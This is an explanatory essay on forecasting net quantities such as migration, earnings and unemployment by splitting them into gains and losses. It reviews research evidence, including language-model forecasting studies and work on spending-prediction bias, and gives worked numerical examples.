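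An order is not a net quantity, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over, but the exceptions probably do. Splitting exposes a forecaster to any bias specific to one part, such as a reluctance to run out of stock, and works badly if the parts are very noisy. A suggested figure for each part, such as last year's, should help someone forecasting a net, as it helped the newsvendors, by leaving less room for random error.

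### Language models that answer subquestions first

Language models can research a dozen smaller questions in the time a person takes to read one article, so splitting a question takes them little extra time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting helps in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They took 500 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025, such as whether the Spanish government's ten-year bond yield would end the year below France's. For each one, a language model wrote three to five subquestions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched them and forecast the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question, either with only the research on that question or with the subquestions and GPT-5's research and forecasts on them as well.

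The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gave every question a 29 percent chance, the share that turned out to be yes in the full set of 1,499 questions, would score about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.141 without the subquestions and 0.132 with them. That improvement of 0.009 is a bit more than half of the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the full set.

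The improvement is borderline, though Bosse and colleagues call it significant. When they redrew the sample of questions 10,000 times, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4 percent of the time, just short of the usual 95. Two differences between the versions could also explain some of the gain. The model researched the subquestions two days later than the main questions, so it may have seen newer information. The version with subquestions also involved several times as much research, and Bosse and colleagues did not test how well the same effort would have worked on the main question alone.

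The whole improvement from subquestions came from calibration, which measures whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The model's calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Its refinement, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

None of this evidence tests subtraction. If the main question is whether British net migration will turn negative, subquestions might cover how many work visas the government will grant or whether more students will leave. A model can weigh the answers in any way, and its final probability need not agree with them. That is closer to a direct estimate by a well-informed forecaster than to a split estimate, so the result supports researching gains and losses separately but is little evidence for forecasting each and subtracting.

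### How useful the subquestions are

A subquestion helps only if its answer would change the forecast. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. For each question, a model had to propose one smaller question that would be answered within a given 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when the answer came out.

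They measure the value of a subquestion by how much it should reduce uncertainty. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0 when the outcome is certain. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance, and a subquestion that is equally likely to be answered yes or no would move that chance to 80 or 20 percent. H(0.8) and H(0.2) are both 0.72, so the subquestion is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. In reality only one of the two answers happens, so Dai and colleagues use a formula for the observed price change that gives the same value on average.

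The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving a price from 50 to about 57 percent. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50 to 55 percent. Always picking the moment of the largest price change in the window would have scored 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50 to 71 percent, but nobody could have known that moment in advance. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. More capable models scored higher, so later ones may do better.

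Small differences in wording greatly changed how subquestions scored. For a question on whether items stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.6 generated a subquestion on whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when police arrested two suspects, and the first subquestion scored 0.135 bits. The market had already reacted by the time prosecutors brought charges four days later, and the second scored only 0.002. A forecaster who splits a net quantity can lose information the same way, for example by waiting for official departure figures when visa data would have shown the same thing months earlier.

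Dai and colleagues also gave other models the subquestions together with their actual answers. With subquestions from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The answers deliberately leaked future information, so the improvement shows how much a good subquestion helps a forecaster who already knows its answer. A real forecaster has to estimate the answer, and errors in that estimate would reduce the gain. The same is true of the parts of a net quantity. Knowing next year's arrivals exactly would help anyone forecast net migration, but a forecast of arrivals might not.

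### Whether models know what their forecasts depend on

Asking a model which facts matter is an easy way to find subquestions, but the answers may have little to do with what drives its forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked a model in advance which factual questions its forecasts would disagree on. They then had a model forecast each event many times, extracted the facts on which pairs of forecasts actually disagreed, and compared these with the earlier answers.

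They pooled the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained questions from both. For the basketball games, 13.4 percent did, compared with a baseline of 39.2 percent when they shuffled the list labels at random. For the Metaculus questions, the share was 39.9 percent, against a baseline of 70.9 percent. So the facts that models named in advance overlapped less with the facts their forecasts disagreed on than if the same questions had been split at random.

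For one game, a model predicted that its forecasts would differ on whether free throws would decide the result. They actually differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. On a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ on the airline's cash reserves, but they differed on factors such as a standard bankruptcy-risk score.

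Reber and colleagues tested mostly small models, and on the Metaculus questions the model that made the predictions had not seen the web pages behind the forecasts. Their test also doesn't measure whether the named facts were important. Cash reserves may well decide whether an airline goes bankrupt, but they don't count as a point of disagreement if every forecast is based on the same assumption about them. A shared mistake about the reserves would be a bias, which this method can't detect because it picks up only what varies between forecasts.

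The two main parts of a net quantity follow from its definition, so a forecaster doesn't need a model to find them. The result matters when the forecaster asks a model what will drive arrivals or departures. The model's list may be sensible and still omit the assumptions that make its forecasts differ. Running the forecast several times and comparing the reasoning reveals more of these assumptions. In the basketball games, five forecasts revealed 61 percent of the disagreements that nine forecasts did.

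## Choosing the parts

A forecaster who decides to split a net quantity must still choose the parts. Population growth can be split into births, deaths, arrivals and departures, as Armstrong (2001) suggests in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, or into the growth of each region. A few checks, most of which take little effort, help show whether a particular split is likely to beat a direct estimate.

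### Do the parts have different causes?

The best reason to separate two parts is that they have different causes. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of highway deaths, which tend to rise as people drive more miles and fall as cars and roads get safer. It is hard to predict whether total deaths will rise or fall, but much easier to predict that miles will grow and deaths per mile will fall. A forecaster can extend each trend and multiply the results. If miles grow by 2 percent a year and deaths per mile fall by 3 percent, deaths fall by about 1 percent a year.

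In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) sort such expectations into five kinds. Growth forces push a series up and decay forces push it down, whatever its past trend. Supporting forces push it further along its past trend, opposing forces push against that trend, and regressing forces pull it back towards some normal level. Highway deaths don't fit any one kind, because growth and decay act on them at once, but miles driven (growth) and deaths per mile (decay) each do.

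In *Decomposition by causal forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) tested splitting on 12 annual series with conflicting causes, covering car and airline accidents, airline revenues, computer sales and cigarette production. They expected splitting to work when uncertainty was high, when forecasters could name different causes for the parts, when those causes implied trends in different directions, and when each part was easier to forecast than the whole. Nine series met these conditions at least partly, and splitting cut their forecast error by more than half. It made little difference for the other three.

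The published abstract counts 800 forecasts, but the later review by Armstrong and colleagues counts 575 and doesn't explain the difference. The reported gain also varies. The 2005 text gives 56 percent, which the review calls a typographical error. The review gives 64 percent, but Armstrong and colleagues gave 60 percent in a 2014 draft. All three figures are more than half, so the main result stands. But several hundred overlapping forecasts from 12 series are much weaker evidence than several hundred separate tests, and three series are very little evidence that splitting is harmless when the conditions fail.

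Knowing which way a cause pushes a series is most useful when the past trend runs the other way. Armstrong and colleagues describe a test on 20 annual series with such conflicts. Ignoring the trend and forecasting no change reduced the typical error by 18 percent one year ahead and by 40 percent six years ahead. Forecasters can't make this correction to a total whose causes push it in both directions, because they have no expected direction to compare with the trend.

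The highway split is a product with opposing trends. In a net, gains and losses push in opposite directions whenever both are growing. Suppose a shop has revenue of 100, growing by 5 percent a year, and costs of 95, growing by 6 percent. Its earnings fall from 5 to 4.3 in the first year, and continuing that fall of 0.7 a year would give earnings of 0.8 in year six. Extending revenue and costs separately gives 134.0 − 134.8, a small loss. But this forecast is sensitive to the growth rates. If costs grew by 5.5 percent instead of 6, the shop would still earn 3.0 in year six.

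Separate trends also miss sudden changes. US traffic deaths fell 25 percent, from 43,510 in 2005 to 32,479 in 2011, according to the National Academies. The steady trends in the example above would have produced a drop of about 6 percent over six years. Roads & Bridges' *It Wasn't All Bad* attributes the decline to a slow improvement in safety and the recession that began in the middle of the period. Extending past trends in miles and deaths per mile would have captured the improvement in safety but not the effect of the recession.

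### Can the forecaster predict each part?

The forecaster can check this on past data with a hold-out test. They set aside the most recent years, forecast them using only the earlier data, and compare the errors. To get more forecasts from a short record, they can add one year at a time and forecast again from each new starting point. Tessier and Armstrong got 28 forecasts from seven years this way.

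When a net forecast is made by subtracting forecast losses from forecast gains, the difference needs testing. Suppose a gym holds out five years of data, forecasts how many people will join and leave, and also forecasts the change in membership directly. The table gives the errors, calculated as forecast minus outcome.

| Year | Joiners | Leavers | Split net | Direct net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +30 | +10 | +30 |
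| 2 | −30 | −40 | +10 | −20 |
| 3 | +50 | +20 | +30 | +40 |
| 4 | −20 | −30 | +10 | −10 |
| 5 | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Average miss | 30 | 26 | 12 | 22 |

Splitting the net into joiners and leavers gives the gym a more accurate forecast, even though it misses each part by more than it misses the net directly. The two errors usually have the same sign, so they partly cancel in the subtraction. A rule that each part should be easier to forecast than the whole would reject this split. The rule can also accept a bad split, because the break-even test implies that when the errors are unrelated, two parts can each be slightly easier to forecast than the net and still give a worse answer after subtraction.

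The test can also show that a split doesn't change the forecast. If a forecaster fits separate straight lines to past gains, losses and nets over the same years, the line for gains minus the line for losses exactly equals the line for nets. The same is true of moving averages of equal length. A split changes the forecast only if it adds something, such as percentage growth rates, a different method for each part, or news that affects only one part.

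When there are too few years to hold any out for testing, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum suggest that past variability may be an adequate substitute. A part that has stayed close to its trend is probably easy to forecast. The review uses the coefficient of variation, which is the typical distance from the trend divided by the average level. That suits products, but a forecaster of a net has to compare variability, like errors, in the net's own units. If revenue averages £100 and strays from its trend by £3, costs average £95 and stray by £3, and earnings average £5 and stray by £1, the coefficients are about 3 percent for revenue and costs and 20 percent for earnings, even though earnings vary least in pounds.

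### Does one part depend on the other?

Some losses reverse earlier gains. Suppose 60 percent of a country's immigrants leave two years after they arrive, nobody else leaves, and arrivals drop from 900,000 a year to 600,000 in year 3. The figures below are in thousands.

| Year | Arrivals | Departures | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 540 | 360 |
| 2 | 900 | 540 | 360 |
| 3 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
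| 4 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| 5 | 600 | 360 | 240 |

Someone who saw only the first four nets would probably guess 60,000 for year 5. Extending arrivals and departures separately would give the same answer, since both were flat in years 3 and 4. Only a forecaster who works out departures from earlier arrivals would expect 240,000. Arrivals in Britain roughly halved between the year to March 2023 and the year to June 2026, and if many people from the peak years are still leaving, part of the fall in net migration is temporary.

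Modelling the link between arrivals and departures also makes their errors partly cancel. If the forecast of arrivals is 100,000 too high every year, the forecast of departures will be 60,000 too high from the third year on, and the net will be only 40,000 too high.

In a 1990 paper, *Requiem for the Net Migrant*, the demographer Andrei Rogers argued against forecasting net migration directly. A forecaster who uses a net rate divides net migration by the population of the destination and assumes that the ratio will stay the same. Plane's *Requiem for the Fixed‐Transition‐Probability Migrant* accepts the objection that this is the wrong population to divide by. A city's residents are the only people who can leave it, but everyone who moves in comes from elsewhere.

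Suppose a city of 1 million loses 5 percent of its residents to the rest of the country each year, and 0.7 percent of the 10 million people elsewhere move in. That is 70,000 arrivals and 50,000 departures, a net gain of 2 percent. If the net rate stays at 2 percent, the city will have 1.49 million people after 20 years. If the two separate rates stay constant, it will have 1.24 million, because a bigger city has more residents to lose and fewer people outside to attract. With separate rates, the city will be gaining about 6,000 people a year by then, compared with 30,000 at the constant net rate. Fixed rates for each flow are also an assumption, and Plane rejects them too in his title, but they can't keep a city growing at 2 percent until everyone in the country lives there.

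In *The Impact of Migration on Future Population Change*, Buettner and Muenz (2024) project migration bilaterally, following people from each origin to each destination. Every departure from one country is then an arrival in another, so net migration adds up to zero worldwide, as it must. Separate net forecasts for each country may not add up to zero.

Unemployment provides the best evidence that modelling the flows pays off. The monthly change in unemployment is a net, the people who become unemployed minus those who stop being unemployed, and the second number depends on how many people are unemployed to begin with. Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, therefore forecast rates instead of numbers of people. If s is the monthly rate at which workers lose or leave jobs and f is the rate at which unemployed people find them, unemployment moves towards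 a steady level of

u* = s / (s + f)

and each month it closes a share 1 − e^−(s+f) of the gap.

Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when a recession begins, and the monthly separation rate s rises to 0.04 while the job-finding rate f falls to 0.40. The steady-state unemployment rate jumps to 9.1 percent, and unemployment closes 36 percent of the gap each month, reaching about 6.5, 7.4 and then 8.0 percent. Inflows to unemployment initially exceed outflows by 1.8 points a month. Holding that net constant would give a forecast of 10.4 percent after three months, because it ignores that more people find jobs as more become unemployed. Net hiring in work exposed to AI also changes with the number of people employed in it, since only people who hold such jobs can leave them.

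Barnichon and Nekarda forecast the two rates with a statistical model that also uses job vacancies and new claims for unemployment insurance, then feed them into the formula. In a comparison that included professional forecasters and Federal Reserve staff, the model's near-term misses, scored by root mean squared error, were about 30 percent smaller than those of its closest rival. The model did especially well around recessions. Combining its forecasts with those of the professionals and a simple time-series model gave an error about 35 percent lower than the professionals' alone for the current quarter and about 15 percent lower for the next.

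The advantage at longer horizons depends on how fast people move into and out of unemployment. In Barnichon and Garda (2016), *Forecasting unemployment across countries*, the method beat professional forecasts in all six countries tested: France, Germany, Spain, the UK, Japan and the US. US unemployment closes 90 percent of the gap to the rate implied by current flows in about four months, so today's flows help a lot in predicting next quarter's unemployment but little in predicting next year's. In Germany, closing the gap takes almost three years, and in Europe the method gave large improvements even a year ahead. Those improvements also required persistent flows, because a slow response doesn't help if the flows soon change. The results look somewhat better than they should because Barnichon and Garda chose the version of the model with the smallest errors in each country, although they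 report that other versions changed little.

### Is today's level uncertain?

Many forecasts start from the latest figure and add an expected change, so an error in the latest figure carries over into the forecast. Tessier and Armstrong studied sales of US hotels and motels, which the Department of Commerce estimated each year and then revised. Its first estimate for 1968 was $7.3 billion, followed by $7.6 billion, $7.1 billion and finally $6.5 billion. A 1969 forecast based on the first estimate would have started about 12 percent too high.

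Tessier and Armstrong built a second estimate of each year's sales from population, corporate profits, room rates, aircraft speed and travel between cities. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error in the current level from 10.5 to 4.4 percent. Using this average as the starting point reduced the forecast error from 15.4 to 11.0 percent with one model of change and from 11.2 to 6.2 percent with another.

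Tessier and Armstrong present their comparison as evidence for splitting a series into level and change, but it measures the value of a better starting level. Every forecast added a change to a level, and only the starting level differed. With the first model, the gain was large one year ahead (an error of 7.2 percent against 15.9) and had vanished by year four. The 28 forecasts also overlap and come from a single market. Tessier and Armstrong urge researchers to be skeptical until there is more evidence.

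Past revisions to the starting figure show whether it deserves this much attention. Suppose a forecaster's typical miss is 50,000 people, and the typical error in the starting figure is 15,000 and unrelated to the other errors. Because unrelated errors combine as squares, a perfect starting figure would only reduce the miss to about 47,700. If the typical error in the starting figure were 40,000, a perfect one would reduce the miss to 30,000.

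Uncertainty in the levels matters more when the net is calculated by subtracting one level from another. If a city of 1 million people grows by 20,000 a year, a count that is 1 percent off is wrong by half a year's growth. Armstrong cites an example by Alonso in which the forecaster knew the current population to within 1 percent and understood the process of change perfectly, but the forecast of change over two periods still had an interval of plus or minus 37 percent. In such cases, it is better to use direct records of births, deaths and moves if they exist.

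### How many parts?

A forecaster can keep dividing departures, first by visa type, then by nationality, then by age. Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, analyzed a related problem mathematically. In their analysis, a forecaster lists possible events, estimates the quantity under each, and weights the estimates by the events' probabilities. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance of a visa cap, and the forecaster expects net migration of 50,000 with the cap and 150,000 without it, the forecast is 0.3 × 50,000 + 0.7 × 150,000 = 120,000.

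Earlier analyses assumed that the forecaster would judge each event with the same precision no matter how many events there were. Andradóttir and Bier call this assumption unreasonable and, for some of the quantities involved, mathematically impossible. When they let precision change with the number of events, they found that splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in still others helps only when the number of events is close to the best one.

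A similar calculation works for dividing one side of a net. Suppose a forecaster can predict total departures of 600,000 with a typical error of 10 percent and is considering dividing them into equal groups. The two middle columns assume the same percentage error for each group. The last column shows how large each group's error can get before dividing becomes worse than forecasting the total.

| Groups | Error in total, unrelated errors | Error in total, correlation 0.3 | Largest useful error per group, correlation 0.3 |
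|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 41,000 | 14.5% |
| 16 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 17% |
| 64 | 7,500 | 33,000 | 18% |

When errors are correlated, most of the benefit comes from the first few groups. Going from 16 groups to 64 reduces the error by only 2,000 people, and probably no one could forecast 64 small groups, many with patchy records, to within 18 percent each. It makes sense to stop dividing when the next division would require the forecaster to guess the numbers.

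It also helps to divide the side with the larger error first. If the error is 60,000 for gains and 20,000 for losses, and the two errors are unrelated, the net has an error of about 63,000. Halving the error in gains reduces that to about 36,000, while halving the error in losses reduces it only to about 61,000.

### Faults of definition

Even good forecasts of the parts give a wrong net if the parts overlap, because the overlap is counted twice. Suppose a shop sells goods for 100, gives refunds of 3 and has other costs of 92, so it earns 5. If the bookkeeper deducts the refunds from sales and the forecaster also lists them as a cost, the forecast net is 97 − 95 = 2.

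Missing parts are harder to see. The simplest version of Barnichon and Nekarda's model has only employed and unemployed people, although far more people enter or leave the labor force than enter or leave unemployment. They also built a version with all six flows between working, looking for work and doing neither. The two versions performed about equally well, which Barnichon and Garda attribute to the noisier data the fuller version needs. The simple version works because Barnichon and Nekarda take the outflow rate from the data and set the inflow rate to whatever explains the remaining change in unemployment, so the inflow rate absorbs whatever the model leaves out. When a forecaster takes gains from one source and losses from another, neither estimate adjusts for what is missing.

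Gains and losses also have to cover the same period. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 95 for the calendar year, and its costs are growing by 10 percent a year. If the forecaster uses costs for the twelve months to the following March, they come to 97.3, and estimated earnings fall from 5 to 2.7. Unemployment forecasters face a similar problem every month. The US report published in early October 2012 gave the flows between August and September, but forecasting October's unemployment required the flows between September and October.

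Definitions can differ between sources or change over time. Sander, Abel and Riosmena (2014) note that countries define an international migrant differently, so departures recorded by one country may not match arrivals recorded by another. Barnichon and Nekarda count people unemployed for less than five weeks as newly unemployed. In the US recession of 2008–09, however, an unusually large share of people who had just lost jobs reported longer spells, which made the exit rate from unemployment look lower than it was.

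A forecaster can catch many of these faults by subtracting past losses from past gains and comparing the result with the published net for each year. A steady gap suggests a missing or overlapping part, which the forecaster can add or remove. A sudden jump in the gap may mean that a definition changed or someone made a mistake. Armstrong recounts that the economist Robert Solow, in a 1957 paper, spent about half a page on a hypothesis about why the data for 1943 to 1949 had shifted upwards. A year later, Hogan showed that the shift came from errors in arithmetic.

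## Estimating the parts and combining them

A forecaster should estimate the net directly and write it down before estimating the parts. This takes only a minute, and it is hard to do without bias later, because someone who has just calculated that 100 − 95 is 5 will probably find 5 plausible. At the end, the forecaster can check the split estimate against the direct one and average the two.

A forecaster who writes down a direct estimate of the net first may adjust the parts to match it. Someone who expects £3,200 of income and thinks they will have £400 left may put expenses at £2,800 to make the figures agree. Comparing the two nets is then uninformative. It is better to estimate expenses from bills and bank statements and ignore the £400 until the end.

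Each part needs a range as well as a best estimate. An 80 percent range is convenient, with a 10 percent chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10 percent chance that it falls above. If errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation is the width of this range divided by 2.56, so a revenue forecast of 87 to 113 implies a standard deviation of about 10.

People tend to make such ranges too narrow, as the programming students did when they estimated their working times. Someone who has kept old forecasts can measure how much too narrow theirs are. If only 12 of 20 past "80 percent" ranges contained the outcome, they were in effect 60 percent ranges. With normal errors, a 60 percent range extends 0.84 standard deviations either side of the middle and an 80 percent range extends 1.28, so the next range should be about one and a half times as wide.

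### Looking up a past rate

A past rate is the usual size of a part in the past, such as a driver's average weekly pay or the share of a gym's members who leave each month. People often ignore past rates when they predict their own behavior. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people predicted how long their tasks would take from their plans rather than from relevant past experience, and underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

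Forecasts of income have a similar bias. Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2024), in *Income Prediction Bias in the Gig Economy*, asked 49 drivers for a small ride-hailing company to predict their pay for the coming week. The drivers predicted $467 on average and earned $335. According to the company's records, they had averaged $351 a week over the previous eight weeks. A forecast equal to that average would have been 5 percent too high, while the drivers' predictions were 39 percent too high. (The paper gives 28 percent because it divides the error by the prediction.) The drivers' predictions distinguished high earners from low earners about as well as the records did, so the records were better mainly because they were less biased.

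In another study, Howard and colleagues tested whether a reminder of past pay would help about 600 food-delivery workers predict the next week's pay. One group made a prediction without the reminder and overestimated by $66, or 25 percent. Another group first estimated their total pay for the past four weeks, saw the weekly average, and used it to make their prediction. They overestimated by $31, or 12.5 percent.

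Some bias may have remained because the workers recalled their past pay instead of looking it up. Pires (2024), in *How Much Can You Make?*, compared the memories of 454 American gig workers with screenshots of their earnings. They remembered their weekly pay as 31 percent higher than it was, and good weeks counted for more than bad ones. An extra $100 in the best of the last four weeks was associated with a $57 rise in remembered weekly pay, compared with $26 for an extra $100 in the worst week. Payslips or accounts are therefore a better source for a past rate than memory.

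The gig workers in that study overestimated their pay by 31 percent and underestimated their expenses by 22 percent. When Pires subtracted their remembered expenses from their remembered pay, the resulting net pay was 46 percent too high. Correct subtraction did not remove the bias in the two parts. The figure for actual expenses is also an estimate, based on the type and age of each worker's car.

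A past rate is also more useful if it is for the part of the forecast that is uncertain. The delivery workers who predicted without a reminder expected to work 22 hours and worked 16, but they predicted their hourly pay almost exactly. Their hours in recent weeks would have been the most useful thing for them to look up.

### Prompting for unusual losses

Howard and colleagues (2022) followed 187 members of a Canadian credit union for five weeks. The members predicted their spending at the start of each week, then logged in to their bank accounts at the end and reported what they had spent. In the first four weeks, their predictions were too low by an average that ranged from $55 to $106 a week. Their predictions for the whole month were 15.5 percent too low.

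Before the fifth week, the researchers asked half of the members to type three reasons why their expenses might differ from those of a typical week. These members overpredicted their expenses by $7 on average, while the others underpredicted by $80. The two groups spent about the same, so the prompt had improved the predictions. Many individual predictions were still wrong, and about 48 percent of the prompted members underpredicted, compared with 66 percent of the others.

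Howard and colleagues attribute the bias to the way people's spending varies. When 55 students predicted their expenses aloud, 84 percent mentioned typical ones such as groceries, and only half added anything for the unexpected. A week's spending can't fall far below the typical amount, but a car repair can push it far above. The average week therefore costs more than the most common kind of week, and unusual expenses mostly add to the total.

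An experiment with 1,738 users of a British personal finance app fits this explanation. Spending on online shopping is more skewed towards occasional large amounts than spending on groceries. People underpredicted their online shopping by 32 percent without a prompt, but came within about 2 percent after giving at least one reason why their spending might be unusual. For groceries, the prompt reduced the underprediction only from 22 to 16 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

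The dollar and pound figures in these studies are averages calculated on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very large bills. Someone budgeting for a year has to pay the large bills in full, so they may need to predict a little more than these results suggest.

The prompt did not improve income forecasts. In the study of delivery workers, a third group listed two reasons their hours might differ from usual and overestimated their pay by $74, compared with $66 for the group without a prompt. Howard and colleagues had expected most of these to be reasons for working less. A household forecaster should therefore think about unusual expenses but base the income forecast on past income. For other net quantities, past figures can show which part needs the prompt. If a part's average is well above its median, occasional large values are raising the average, and a forecast based on typical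 values will be too low.

### How listing items changes an estimate

Psychologists use the word "unpacking" for breaking something into named components before judging it. The idea comes from support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. In symbols, the judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

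where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Imagine that someone's support for "net migration will turn negative" is 2 and their support for "it will stay positive" is 3, so they give a 40 percent chance of a negative net. A colleague then asks them to consider a visa cap, departing students, or any other cause of a negative net. If the detailed description brings more evidence to mind and support rises to 3, the judged chance becomes 50 percent, although the question has not changed.

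Experiments in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) confirmed that people judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked into specific cases, and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. A forecaster who lists five reasons the net quantity might fall and none that it might rise will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of a fall.

Kruger and Evans (2004) applied the idea to estimating how long tasks take. In one experiment, some people listed the steps needed to format a document, such as adding italics and special characters, before estimating how long the job would take. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues report in *Bigger Not Better* that these people gave longer estimates than people who made no list, and underestimated the time less.

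A longer estimate is more accurate only if the original was too short. Peetz and colleagues tested this with spending. In each of their studies, some people listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and others predicted the total first. The table gives average predictions and actual spending in dollars.

| What people predicted | Predicted, no list | Spent | Predicted, after listing | Spent |
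|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coming week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| The coming week (last study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing raised the predictions every time. It removed the bias in predictions for a whole week, but it produced overestimates for weekends, vacations and single events, where the original predictions had been more accurate. In the first study, people bought only about half of the items they had listed, so even their accurate totals were partly a coincidence. The lists also didn't make people better at predicting who would spend more than others. Listing therefore mainly shifts the bias and does little to reduce random error.

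Listing may have no natural stopping point. In another of their 2022 experiments, Howard and colleagues asked people for zero, three or ten reasons why next week's expenses might be unusual, and the average predictions were $162, $238 and $276. The increase from three reasons to ten could be due to chance, and nobody checked these predictions against actual spending.

The estimate also depends on which parts are listed. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 Italian students how long the same document-formatting task would take. The task was like the one Kruger and Evans had used. Students who read only a general description estimated 8.5 minutes on average. The average fell to 6.2 minutes when the description mentioned quick steps (adding italics and boldface) and rose to 12.7 minutes when it mentioned a slow step (adding phonetic characters).

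In a further experiment, students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, which comes at the start, than when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, which comes at the end. Mentioning showering and getting dressed, which most people think of anyway, made no reliable difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that naming an item people would not otherwise have considered draws their attention to it, so the estimate moves towards what it suggests. Nobody performed the tasks, so the experiments don't show which estimates were most accurate.

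Kruger and Evans had people write their own lists, whereas Hadjichristidis and colleagues supplied the items. In practice, some forecasters start with a blank page and others fill in a standard budget form. On a form with lines for "postage" and "stationery", the small items may lower the estimate. Huang (2021) found no benefit from unpacking a to-do list in an online experiment.

When forecasting a net, the danger is listing one side in more detail than the other. A company might know its revenue customer by customer but have only one figure for costs. If true revenue is 100 and true costs are 95, and listing customers raises the revenue estimate by 6 percent, the net comes out as 11 instead of 5. If listing raises both estimates by 6 percent, the net is 5.3. A household usually has the opposite imbalance, with one line for wages and thirty for bills. The extra detail lowers its forecast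 of spare money, which may be a useful correction or an overcorrection.

The forecaster can check a list for bias by drawing up the same kind of list for last year, without looking at the accounts, and comparing it with what happened. If the remembered list comes to 108 and the accounts show 100, this way of listing seems to add about 8 percent, and the forecaster can reduce the new total accordingly. This is a better check than using the same number of items on each side, which is not enough because some items raise an estimate more than others.

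### Which figures to subtract

The subtraction is better done on paper or in a spreadsheet, because people who judge a net by eye tend to neglect expenses. The forecaster also has to choose which figure to use for each part. Most people's best estimate is the value they consider most likely, or the mode, but subtracting modes gives the wrong answer if one part is skewed.

A household with an income of £520 a week spends £500 in most weeks, but in one week out of ten it has an extra bill of £400. Its most likely spending is £500, which leaves £20. Its average spending is £540, so over a year it will lose about £20 a week.

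The same problem affects gains. A common model for a skewed quantity is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. The quantity can't fall below zero, but it can be several times its usual size. If m is the median and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

mode = m × e^(−s²)

mean = m × e^(s²/2)

Take a gain with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and a known loss of 95.

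| Figure used for the gain | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 78 | 95 | −17 |
| Median | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Mean | 113 | 95 | 18 |

A forecaster who subtracts the most likely loss from the most likely gain predicts a net loss of 17, although the mean result is a net gain of 18 and the chance of a net gain is 54 percent. Subtracting the means avoids this error, because the mean of a difference always equals the difference of the means, whatever the shapes of the two distributions and however their errors are related. Modes and medians do not generally have this property.

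A forecaster scored on squared error should report the mean net. The median is better for absolute error, and here it is 5 because the loss is known. When both parts are uncertain and at least one is skewed, the easiest way to find the median net is to simulate it.

Asking people for a mean directly may not work well. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues, people saw 52 weekly expense amounts, one at a time, and then predicted the next. The average was $200 for everyone, but some people saw slightly skewed amounts, the most common of which was $190. These people predicted $191 on average, while people who saw a symmetric set predicted $198.

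Asking for the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile, then working out the mean from them, is easier. A common rule of thumb weights them 30, 40 and 30 percent. For the gain above, the three points are about 53, 100 and 190, so the rule gives 0.3 × 53 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 190 = 113, which matches the exact mean.

### The range of the net

Subtracting the ends of the parts' ranges usually gives too wide a range for the net. In the earlier example, gains are 100 and losses are 95, with normal errors of 10 percent. The 80 percent ranges are 87 to 113 for gains and 83 to 107 for losses. The low end for gains minus the high end for losses is −20, and the high end for gains minus the low end for losses is 30. The range from −20 to 30 is an 80 percent range for the net only if the errors have a correlation of −1, so that gains are lowest exactly when losses are highest. If the errors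 are unrelated, it covers 93 percent of outcomes.

To get the correct 80 percent range, the forecaster multiplies the standard deviation of the net by 1.28. Adding the result to the best estimate of 5 gives the top of the range, and subtracting it gives the bottom. To get the chance that the net is positive, the forecaster divides 5 by the standard deviation and looks up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

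| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation of net | Chance that net is positive | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16.9 | 62% | −17 to 27 |
| 0 | 13.8 | 64% | −13 to 23 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 70% | −8 to 18 |
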